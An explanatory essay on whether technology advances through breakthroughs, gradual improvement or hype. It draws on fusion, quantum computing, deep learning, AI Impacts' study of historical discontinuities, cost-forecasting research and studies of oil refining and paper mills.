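# Breakthroughs, gradual progress and hype in fusion, quantum computing and deep learning

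## What do "breakthrough", "gradual progress" and "hype cycle" mean?

Historians, economists and forecasters disagree about how technology advances. Some hold that the important advances come as breakthroughs, which are single discoveries or inventions that make possible what was out of reach a year earlier. Others attribute most advances to gradual progress, meaning many small improvements, few of them newsworthy, whose effects compound. Public attention follows its own pattern, tending to swing between neglect and excitement. The advisory firm Gartner calls one version of this pattern the hype cycle.

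Fusion power, quantum computing and deep learning are good cases for studying breakthroughs, gradual progress and hype. Each has decades of research behind it, and newspapers have reported announcements in each field as turning points. The three also differ greatly in how close they are to everyday use. People use deep learning daily, while no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

### Four curves

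Arguments about whether a technology is "arriving" often go wrong because the two sides have different quantities in mind. Capability is performance on a stated measure, such as the temperature of a plasma or the error rate of a chip. Usefulness is whether the technology beats the alternative for a given job, taking price into account. Adoption is the number of people or firms that use it. Expectations are what researchers, firms, investors and the public believe it will soon do. These four quantities can follow different curves over time.

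A hypothetical strawberry-picking machine costs 90 cents to run for every basket's worth of berries it tries to pick, and a failed attempt leaves the berry on the plant. A human crew costs $1.20 a basket. This example uses news coverage as a proxy for expectations.

| Year | Successes per 100 attempts | Cost per basket | Farms using it | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $1.80 | 0% | 2 |
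| 2 | 60 | $1.50 | 0% | 3 |
| 3 | 70 | $1.29 | 0% | 5 |
| 4 | 80 | $1.13 | 1% | 900 |
| 5 | 90 | $1.00 | 4% | 300 |

Capability rises by ten points every year. The machine becomes useful between years three and four, when it starts to cost less than the crew. Adoption barely changes because growers replace equipment slowly. Expectations jump in year four, after someone films a machine clearing a field, then fall in year five even though the machine has just had its best season. A newspaper reader would date the invention to year four, which an engineer at the company would find absurd.

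High expectations can attract a lot of money before a technology is useful. *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026) reported that the fusion industry had raised $14.2 billion since 2021 for a technology still unproven at commercial scale.

### S-curves, experience curves and the hype cycle

The S-curve describes performance or adoption that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. For performance, engineers spend years on failed experiments, then learn what works, and finally reach a physical limit, such as the power of the wind for sailing ships. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course tells students that the curve is "not a magic forecasting tool". The shape is easy to recognise afterwards, but someone in the middle of the curve does not know where the top is.

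An experience curve relates the cost of a product to the total quantity that manufacturers have ever made of it:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^−b

Here a is the cost of the first unit and b sets how fast the cost falls. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines the learning rate as the relative fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative output, which is 1 − 2^−b. If b is 0.322, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about $10.70. The percentage stays constant, but each doubling requires twice as much new production as the one before.

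The relation is also called Wright's law, after the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright, who described it for aircraft in 1936. Solar panels are the standard modern example. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, their price fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while cumulative capacity doubled almost 21 times. The article gives a learning rate of 20%, an average across several studies, but its own figures for 1976 and 2019 imply about 24%, so the rate is only approximate. The law doesn't hold for every technology, since bicycles, fridges and coal power plants have not become exponentially cheaper with production. It is also possible that lower prices cause higher output. The best evidence against that comes from weapons production in the Second World War, when military need set demand regardless of price. Costs fell faster as output surged, and the fall slowed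 again when the war ended.

A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) measures the size of a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

The hype cycle concerns expectations. Gartner divides it into five stages:

- Innovation trigger: an early demonstration or potential breakthrough draws publicity to a technology that often has no usable product.
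- Peak of inflated expectations: success stories spread, along with many failures, and some companies act while most do not.
- Trough of disillusionment: experiments fail to deliver, interest wanes, and some producers go under.
- Slope of enlightenment: suppliers bring out second- and third-generation products, and buyers learn where the technology pays.
- Plateau of productivity: mainstream adoption takes off.

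The vertical axis of Gartner's original chart is labelled "visibility", not performance, though the curve is easy to misread as the technology getting better, then worse, then better again. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) sets the hype curve beside a performance S-curve and an adoption curve. It places the peak of hype at a time when almost nobody has bought the technology and its products, if there are any, perform poorly. By its account, adoption is often well under 5% of the potential market at the foot of the slope and reaches about 30% at the start of the plateau. The paper also asserts that most technologies follow this pattern because human attitudes stay the same whatever the invention. The chart itself is no evidence for that empirical claim.

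### Fusion power

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The product has slightly less mass than the original nuclei, and the difference is released as energy. The easiest reaction combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Positively charged nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which requires temperatures of tens or hundreds of millions of degrees. That heat strips the electrons from the atoms and turns the fuel into a plasma, a cloud of charged particles. According to IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a plasma that touched the container wall would melt it and cool below fusion temperatures. Keeping the hot fuel together long enough to react is called confinement. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber, confines the fuel with magnetic fields. The inertial method crushes a small capsule of fuel, usually with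 lasers, so fast that some of it fuses before it can fly apart. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Kim Budil, director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, called the laser method "hot and fast" and the tokamak "low and slow".

Fusion researchers often track progress with the triple product, which is the fuel's density times its temperature times the energy confinement time, a measure of how long the plasma holds its heat. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculated that an idealised deuterium–tritium plasma at about 160 million degrees produces as much fusion power as the fuel absorbs when its triple product reaches 4.6 × 10^20 (in particles per cubic metre, times kiloelectronvolts, times seconds). Ignition, where the reactions keep the plasma hot without outside heating, requires about six times that. Density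 and confinement time can make up for each other, but temperature cannot make up for either, so a machine with a high triple product at the wrong temperature may produce little fusion.

Fusion gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel or, in a laser experiment, to the capsule assembly. Q = 1 is scientific breakeven. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports that the National Ignition Facility, a laser facility at Livermore, passed breakeven in December 2022 with a Q of 1.5 and reached 4.13 in April 2025. It was still the only machine to have passed breakeven in August 2026, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), an article from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that hopes its own tokamak will be next.

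Scientific breakeven leaves out the electricity that runs the machine. For a plant that feeds part of its output back into its own heating systems, Wurzel and Hsu define an engineering gain, the electricity sent to the grid divided by the electricity fed back:

engineering gain = (efficiency of making electricity) × (efficiency of heating) × (Q + 1) − 1

Suppose the plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity and its heating systems deliver half of the electricity they draw. At Q = 1, it generates 40 units of electricity for every 100 it uses. It generates as much as it uses only at Q = 4, and at Q = 20 it exports 3.2 units for each unit it uses. If the heating system is a laser that delivers a tenth of the electricity it draws, the plant needs Q = 24 to generate as much as it uses. Wurzel and Hsu judge that practical fusion energy will probably require a Q of at least 20 for magnetic confinement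 and 100 for inertial confinement. The electricity would also have to compete on price.

### Quantum computing

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical object, such as an atom or a tiny superconducting circuit, that can be in either of two such states or in a combination of both. Describing the joint state of n qubits takes 2^n numbers. A quantum algorithm manipulates those numbers so that contributions to wrong answers cancel and contributions to the right one reinforce each other. This gives a large advantage only on certain problems, the most famous being splitting large numbers into their prime factors.

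A quantum computer applies gates, which are elementary operations on one or two qubits, and any gate can fail. Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Computers Cross Critical Error Threshold* recounts early estimates that a practical factoring run would take trillions of operations, and one uncorrected error could ruin it. No one expects to build bare qubits that reliable, which is why researchers are interested in error correction. The simplest form, used on ordinary bits, stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each copy flips with probability p, the vote fails only when at least two copies flip, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. An error rate of 1% therefore falls to about 0.03%. Quantum versions are harder to build because measuring a qubit disturbs it and the correcting operations can also introduce errors. Engineers add extra qubits that they can measure to detect errors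 without revealing the data.

A group of physical qubits that works together in this way forms one logical qubit. Adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, which is around 1% for the surface code, a widely studied scheme that arranges qubits in a grid. Above the threshold, adding qubits introduces more errors than it removes. In December 2024 a Google team published the first clear demonstration of the surface code working below the threshold, with each step up in the size of the code halving the logical error rate. A count of physical qubits is therefore of little use without their error rate.

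### Deep learning

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the answer to the next layer. Deep learning means using networks with many layers. A program sets the weights during training. It runs examples through the network and computes the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this a huge number of times.

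A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Its loss for each word depends on the probability it gave to the actual next word. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2 bits, and a probability of one half gives 1 bit. The overall loss is the average over many words. To produce text, the program draws a likely next word, adds it to the end and repeats.

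Scaling means improving such a network with more computing power, more data and more weights. Over wide ranges, the loss falls smoothly with scale, roughly as a power law. The experience curve has the same mathematical form, with cumulative output in place of computing power. Better training methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance, which is called algorithmic progress. But loss is a rather abstract measure of capability. It isn't what people buy a model for, and a small, steady fall in loss can accompany a large change in whether the model answers a particular kind of question correctly.

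### Two rival pictures

Someone who believes in sudden breakthroughs can accept that preparatory work mattered and still argue that some advances rest on a new principle that refining the old one would never have reached. Nuclear weapons are the best example. In Grace's data, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power over about a thousand years. In 1945, nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT. Chemists could have improved their mixtures for centuries without getting near that figure, because nuclear weapons draw their energy from the nucleus rather than from chemical bonds. If transformative technologies are like this, past trends are a poor guide, and the years before the key discovery are a period of real stagnation on the measure that matters.

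People who think progress is mostly gradual can point to solar panels, whose price fell by 99.6% in four decades through bigger factories, cheaper silicon, more efficient cells and longer-lasting modules, rather than through any single invention. They can also explain many apparent breakthroughs as gradual progress that looks sudden because of the measure chosen or when the public happened to look. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, one of the largest jumps Grace found. Aircraft had been gaining speed and range since 1903, but the gains in speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until an aeroplane could stay up for some 1,600 miles.

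The two pictures differ on whether steady progress in underlying measures should be visible before the jump. Anyone who had followed the range and speed of aircraft year by year had a fair chance of foreseeing the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. But even the most careful study of chemical explosives would have given no chance of foreseeing the atomic bomb in 1945.

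## How often do technologies jump ahead of their trend?

Between 2015 and 2020, the research group AI Impacts collected examples of technologies that jumped ahead of their trend, including the atomic bomb and the first non-stop Atlantic flight. The group wanted to know whether artificial intelligence was likely to improve abruptly, so it looked to other technologies for a base rate, a first estimate of how common such jumps are. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, among them ship size, bridge spans, book production and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

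### Measuring a jump

Suppose a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later a new invention takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so AI Impacts would record a discontinuity of 95 years. For a straight-line trend the rule is:

size of jump in years = (gain since the last data point ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last data point

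If the measure had been rising by 20 units a year, the same gain would have come only five years early. A gain of a given size is therefore a larger jump, measured in years, when the trend is slow.

For exponential trends, the researchers compared ratios. Explosives roughly quadrupled in power, weight for weight, over the thousand years before 1945, and the first nuclear weapons were then about 2,250 times as powerful as the previous record. That is about five and a half quadruplings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the earlier rate. Using more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

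AI Impacts counted any jump of at least ten years as a discontinuity, and any of at least 100 years as a large one. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. When the data are sparse or noisy, a new point can land far from the best guess without being surprising. AI Impacts (2019) points out that, because of the subtraction in the formula, the method registers no jump if a trend stalls for a century and then makes up all the lost ground in a day.

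### The results

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities in 20 of the 38 trends. It traced them to 63 events, since one event can cause jumps in several trends. Ten of those events caused jumps that were both large and robust.

| Year | Event | Measure | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
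| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop Atlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
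| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

On average, large robust jumps accounted for about 14% of a trend's total progress, though they made up only 1.4% of new data points. The other 86% includes smaller and less clear jumps as well as gradual progress. In the 12 trends with at least one large robust jump, such jumps accounted for 38% of progress.

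### Explosives, aircraft and missiles

Governments began to pay for the atomic bomb soon after physicists discovered nuclear fission. Grace notes that by the time people understood that nuclear weapons were possible, building them was already worth attempting on a huge scale. The American programme cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts attributes the jump to the switch from chemical to nuclear energy, rather than to the fact that a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material and so either runs or doesn't.

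The jump disappears if the measure is cost. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT in 1920 (all figures are in 2014 dollars). Spreading the cost of the whole programme over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. This evidence is weak because the price of TNT excludes the rest of a conventional bomb, and the comparison ignores delivery, which took one plane for a nuclear weapon but a fleet for thousands of tons of ordinary bombs. Still, nothing suggests that the first nuclear weapons made explosive power suddenly cheaper.

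The Atlantic flight came about differently. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. By the time aircraft had the range, in June 1919, they were far faster than ships. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots, which AI Impacts measures as a jump of 351 years.

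Until the late 1950s, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was to put it on a ship or a plane. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at around 10,000 knots, against 288 knots for the Lockheed Constellation, which had set a record in 1945. A missile like this burns its engines at the start and then coasts like a thrown ball, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, needs

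horizontal speed = √(g × range ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a range of 1,600 miles, or about 2.6 million metres, the answer is about 3,600 metres per second, which is 7,000 knots. To keep the jump below 100 years, the missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

A ballistic missile therefore could not raise the Atlantic speed record gradually. It would fall into the sea unless it flew more than twenty times as fast as the existing record. Grace argues that an observer could have predicted this jump. Rocket speeds were climbing faster than aircraft speeds, and the formula gives the speed a rocket needs to cross the ocean. Someone who followed only the record for Atlantic crossings would have had no warning.

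### Famous inventions that made no clear jump

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015, or in cases between 1941 and 2008. AI Impacts had expected to see an effect there because many people consider penicillin a breakthrough and syphilis was one of its main early uses. Deaths did fall steeply in the middle of the century, but the fastest drop came slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. The previous drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked nearly as well in patients who took it, though it was much more unpleasant to take. AI Impacts could not tell whether there was abrupt progress in the overall cost of treatment, or in its success among everyone who was offered it, because it found no good way to measure either.

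Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing the seeds from cotton, was an estimated 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend. The data are poor, though, and two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like far bigger jumps, perhaps only because records of the machines in between are missing. American cotton production grew at the same extraordinary rate before Whitney's gin as after it. The two AI trends in the collection, image recognition up to the AlexNet network of 2012 and the ratings of chess programs, contained no discontinuity.

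The printing press is harder to classify. Book prices fell sharply after its invention, but they had fallen about as sharply not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. The change in the growth rate of book production was clearer. The number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it.

### Jumps and growth rates

Grace counted at least one abrupt change in growth rate, as sharp as the one in book production, in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year from then on. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles an hour each year until a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it in 1956, and by 129 miles an hour each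 year after that.

This was a quick count, and Grace says it needs checking. If it is right, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, and the first surprising result may matter more for the new pace it begins than for its own size. The Egyptian pyramids are one exception. Within about a century of Djoser's pyramid, builders had more than doubled its height, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

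### Which measures jump

Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are qualities that are good to have but are not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each and the other 22 averaged 0.7, including smaller and less robust jumps.

Several of the ten clearest jumps improved a feature further than all but a few people wanted. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was around one mile, but the altitude was a side effect of shelling Paris from 75 miles away to frighten its inhabitants. The gun was inaccurate and its barrel wore out quickly. Earlier engineers could perhaps have built something similar but had no reason to. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. Even the first Atlantic telegraph, which was plainly useful, took 16 hours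 to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, offers two reasons why progress might be smoother on measures that people care about, such as cost. One is that people take up a project as soon as it is reasonably good value, before it can become a spectacular bargain. Grace doubts that this explains the atomic bomb. A few years before 1945 even physicists generally thought such a weapon impossible, so no government had considered the project and postponed it. The other is that people search hard for improvements in what they care about, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. Atlantic liners give this some support. From 1841 to 1909 shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest crossing, and the record speed rose mostly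 in small steps.

### Problems with the count

The size of a jump depends on the curve that researchers draw through the earlier data. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any ship before it. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* places it at the transition from wooden to metal ships. AI Impacts had no full record of the world's largest ships and used British warships as a stand-in. Against an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* came about 400 years early. But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along something closer to a hyperbola:

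size = c ÷ (T − year)

Here c is a constant and T is the date at which the curve goes to infinity, in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of this hyperbola, but no ship of any size could have been much further ahead, because the curve reaches infinity about a decade after the *Great Eastern*. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* reports that warships made 17 jumps across two measures when compared with the usual trends, but none of more than ten years when compared with a hyperbolic one. The hyperbola fits the past better, but it was a terrible forecast, since by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

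Deciding which events count as robust also requires judgement. Grace expects the data to contain many small errors, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

A more serious problem is that AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps. It gathered around ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and partly by searching the web for pictures of steep graphs, and left about fifty of them unexamined or unfinished. Twelve of its 38 trends, or 32%, had a large robust jump, and the group describes such figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The 14% figure for progress is also a loose upper bound. Some trends covered only a short period and may have had jumps outside it, but missing those probably skews the figures less than choosing promising cases does.

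Sempere, who had suggested cases to AI Impacts, tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) had a big one, including printing, aviation, radar, transistors and nuclear weapons. He guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which lowered the figure to 8%. That guess is reasonable, since AI Impacts had already examined eight of the technologies on the list and found large robust jumps in three. Sempere's sample is better than AI Impacts' own, but he measured jumps much more loosely, and he admits that his interest in discontinuities may have led him to see too many. The categories also vary in breadth, from condoms to the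 whole of robotics, and a jump is more likely somewhere in a broad field.

Some readers of Sempere's estimate objected to the entire exercise. They argued that a researcher with enough archives and hindsight can find a smooth curve behind almost anything. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve in early 2020, but the pandemic still surprised most governments. European ships improved steadily for centuries, but that did not help the Aztecs. These readers thought it more useful to ask whether a development outpaces the people who have to respond to it. This is a good objection, but it concerns expectations rather than capability. If only a few specialists follow a smooth curve, it can surprise everyone else, so their surprise is not evidence that the technology itself jumped.

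### Cost trends across many technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well past costs predict later ones. It used yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer, with each series covering 10 to 39 years. It tested formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to a past year, forecasting the later costs and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs.

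Wright's law, in which cost falls with cumulative output, gave the best forecasts. A generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. The two are hard to tell apart because production in most of these industries grew exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative output grows as e^(gt), where t is time in years, cost also follows Wright's law with exponent b = m ÷ g. For example, a cost decline of about 10% a year (m = 0.10) with output growing by about 35% a year (g = 0.30) gives b = 0.33, a learning rate of 21%. Nagy and colleagues warn that their data contain too few products with irregular growth to show which law is right.

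The forecasts were useful but far from exact. Across 37,745 comparisons, the square root of the logarithmic error started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 a year, so a typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Some products followed an exponential very closely and others rather poorly. The choice of formula mattered about a tenth as much as the choice of technology.

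Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built a model in which unpredictable shocks accumulate:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. For each forecast they used only the five most recent yearly changes, and they looked up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. In this model the average squared error grows in proportion to

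h + h² ÷ m

where h is the number of years ahead and m the number of past changes used. The first term comes from accumulating shocks and the second from mistakes in estimating the average change. With m = 5, the expression is 1.2 for a one-year forecast, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty.

The actual forecast errors grew in this pattern but were about twice as large as the simple model implied. The model fit well once Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change, so that good and bad years tended to come in runs. Part of this carry-over may be an artefact of using yearly averages. If jumps like those in AI Impacts' list were common in costs, they would have produced many more extreme errors than a bell curve allows, but Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of that. Some trends did break, but not often or badly enough to ruin the forecasts.

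Solar panel prices allow a rough check of the trend against later data. The price had been falling by about 10% a year and was $0.82 per watt in 2013. At that rate, it would have been about $0.45 in 2019. Our World in Data's figure for that year is $0.38.

These studies also have a selection problem. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had been rising. More importantly, a cost series can begin only once there is a product to sell, so solar power has decades of price data and fusion power has none. The cost of an existing product can fall quite predictably even though the arrival of a new kind of product is still a surprise. A record of steamship fares, for example, would have continued smoothly through 1919.

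## Do big inventions or small improvements bring most of the gain?

Every cost trend starts with an invention. Historians and economists have argued since the early twentieth century over how much of the gain comes from inventions and how much from the improvements that follow them. A few have tried to measure the shares using records from oil refineries and factories.

### The case for big inventions

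The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in *The Theory of Economic Development* (English translation 1934) that adding more mail coaches would never produce a railway. He believed that economies develop through breaks like the one from coaches to railways. In his account, an inventor has an idea, an entrepreneur puts it to commercial use, and firms that depend on the old method fail. Schumpeter used the word "innovation" only for the entrepreneur's step.

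In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguished two kinds of invention. A macroinvention is a radical new idea with no clear precedent, such as the hot-air balloon. A microinvention is a small step that makes an existing technique cheaper, more durable or easier to use. Mokyr accepted that microinventions account for most productivity gains. But he argued that they run into diminishing returns, so progress would slow and eventually stop without an occasional macroinvention.

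The management scholars Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman described a repeating cycle. After a breakthrough, firms try many competing versions of the new technology. One version, the dominant design, becomes the standard, and firms make small improvements to it until the next breakthrough. Anderson and Tushman studied the histories of cement, glass and minicomputers and found that a single standard generally followed a breakthrough, provided patents were not a significant factor. This supports their account of the order of events, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came at each stage.

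### The case for accumulation

The sociologist Colum Gilfillan studied the history of ships from the floating log onwards. He concluded in the 1930s that an invention is a gradual accumulation of small details with no clear beginning or end, which would make it a mistake to ask who invented the steamship.

Usher (1955), in *Technical Change and Capital Formation*, objected to the idea that inventions are rare acts of genius. American patent law had adopted that idea, and in 1941 the Supreme Court required a new device to show a "flash of creative genius". Usher thought acts of insight were very common and very small. In his account, someone notices that an existing method works badly. Experiment or luck then brings together what is needed to see a solution, and the main insight follows. Engineers and mechanics then revise the invention over a long period, contributing many further insights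 that most histories leave out.

Usher's history of the locomotive complicates Schumpeter's example. Railways grew out of industrial tram lines, on which horses pulled coal and iron, not from mail coaches. Richard Trevithick ran a steam locomotive on one of these lines in 1804, but it produced too little steam and was too heavy for the cast-iron rails. From 1812 a colliery near Leeds used locomotives that pulled a full load at about 2.5 miles an hour, which was good enough to compete with horses. Timothy Hackworth's *Royal George* of 1826 was clearly better than horses for freight but unsuitable for passengers. In 1829 Robert Stephenson's company built the *Rocket*, which averaged 15 miles an hour in a competition and briefly reached 29. By then engineers had replaced the cast-iron rails with better wrought-iron ones.

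Usher used this history to argue against Schumpeter's theory that the inventor finishes before the entrepreneur starts. Mine owners used locomotives commercially for more than a decade before anyone built a really good one. They risked little because they worked on a small scale and a locomotive only had to match a horse.

The history of steel supports both views. The converter that Henry Bessemer announced in the 1850s was a big advance, because it refined a batch of iron in about 20 minutes, while the older method took eight to ten hours for a much smaller batch. However, ironmasters who tried the converter often got brittle metal, because it worked only on iron free of phosphorus and many ores contained too much. The industry needed two more inventions before it could use the whole range of ores, the open-hearth furnace and a furnace lining that removed phosphorus, which two chemists perfected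 in 1878. By Usher's dates, the full change took 24 years.

Although Usher stressed small insights, he still ranked inventions. He called an improvement "tertiary", and considered it less important, if it did not open up a new use. He gave no measurements to support that ranking.

### Oil refineries

Enos (1962) measured these gains in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, a study of cracking, in which refiners split the large molecules in heavy oil into the smaller ones that make up gasoline. The first commercially successful process, named after the refinery manager William Burton, began in 1913. It used heat and pressure, and workers had to shut it down every day or so for cleaning. Continuous processes, including Tube and Tank, replaced it in the early 1920s. The Houdry process, introduced in 1936, used a catalyst, a substance that promotes the reaction. The Fluid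 process of 1942 used a powdered catalyst that flowed almost like a liquid.

The origins of these processes do not all fit one theory of invention. Three inventors each had the idea of continuous cracking in 1909. Such coincidences impressed the sociologist William Ogburn and his followers, who made invention look inevitable, according to Schmookler's *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962). Eugène Houdry better fits the theory that invention depends on exceptional individuals. He devoted himself and his fortune to catalysts after the First World War, and it took until 1936 to get a commercial plant running.

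Enos divided the life of each process into two phases. The alpha phase runs from the invention to the first commercial plant. The beta phase covers later improvements from larger plants, advances borrowed from other industries and more skilled operation. For each phase he recorded the labour, fuel, raw material and capital needed to produce enough gasoline for 100,000 ton-miles of transport.

The first Burton plant needed 56 hours of labour for that amount. By 1922 improvements had cut this to 9.1 hours. The first Tube and Tank plant needed 12.3 hours, more than the process it was replacing, and improvements cut that to 4.4. The first Houdry plant needed 4.7 hours, slightly more than the improved Tube and Tank process. The Fluid process started at 0.8 hours in 1942 and had reached 0.4 by 1955.

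These figures make it possible to separate the gains from improving a process from the gains from switching to a new one. Improvements cut labour by a factor of 6.2 in the Burton process, 2.8 in Tube and Tank and 2 in Fluid, which multiply to about 34. The total fall was 140-fold, so the switches between processes account for the remaining factor of about 4. The same calculation for the other inputs gives:

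| Input | Total fall, 1913–1955 | From improving processes | From switching processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 140-fold | 34-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Fuel | 13-fold | 7.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Raw material | 3.9-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.0-fold |
| Capital | 2.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold |

Improvement accounted for most of the gain in every input except capital, where improvement and switching processes contributed about equally. The capital figures are the least reliable, because Enos gives them in current dollars and construction costs more than doubled between 1942 and 1955. There are no figures for the Houdry process after its first plant, so any improvements to it count as gains from switching. The table therefore probably understates the share of improvement.

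A defender of big inventions could make two good replies. First, the table starts with the first Burton plant, so it leaves out the gain from being able to crack oil into gasoline commercially at all. Second, nobody could have improved the Fluid process before it was invented, so it is hard to split the credit between the invention and the improvements, much as it is hard to say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

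The figures do show that most of a new process's benefit can come after it is introduced. *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* reports that in 1942 the Fluid process was no more profitable to run than existing ones. Its great potential emerged over the next fifty years through a series of improvements, none as brilliant as the original idea.

### Rayon and paper

The other classic study is of rayon, an artificial fibre made from cellulose. DuPont gave the economist Samuel Hollander free access to thirty years of detailed cost records from several of its plants, which he used in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* to trace where their efficiency gains had come from. According to Tremblay's *Informal Thinkering* (1998), both Hollander and Enos showed that the gains from minor changes can add up to more than the gains from changes that need a lot of capital. DuPont's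 plants are a useful check on the refineries because the cost data come from one firm making one kind of product.

Tremblay studied nine pulp and paper mills in Canada and India, using five to seven years of records from each. He spent five to ten working days at every mill and interviewed managers, engineers and supervisors. Large, occasional investments explained little of the difference in performance between mills. Continuing series of smaller investments, often linked to the large ones, mattered much more, as did a steady stream of changes too minor for accountants to record as investments.

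Tremblay's results from the paper mills are better evidence about how to run a mill than about where a century of progress in papermaking came from. Paper companies usually buy their big new machines from outside suppliers, so competing mills can buy similar ones. A machine that doubled every mill's output would explain none of the difference between them, but it would account for much of the industry's progress.

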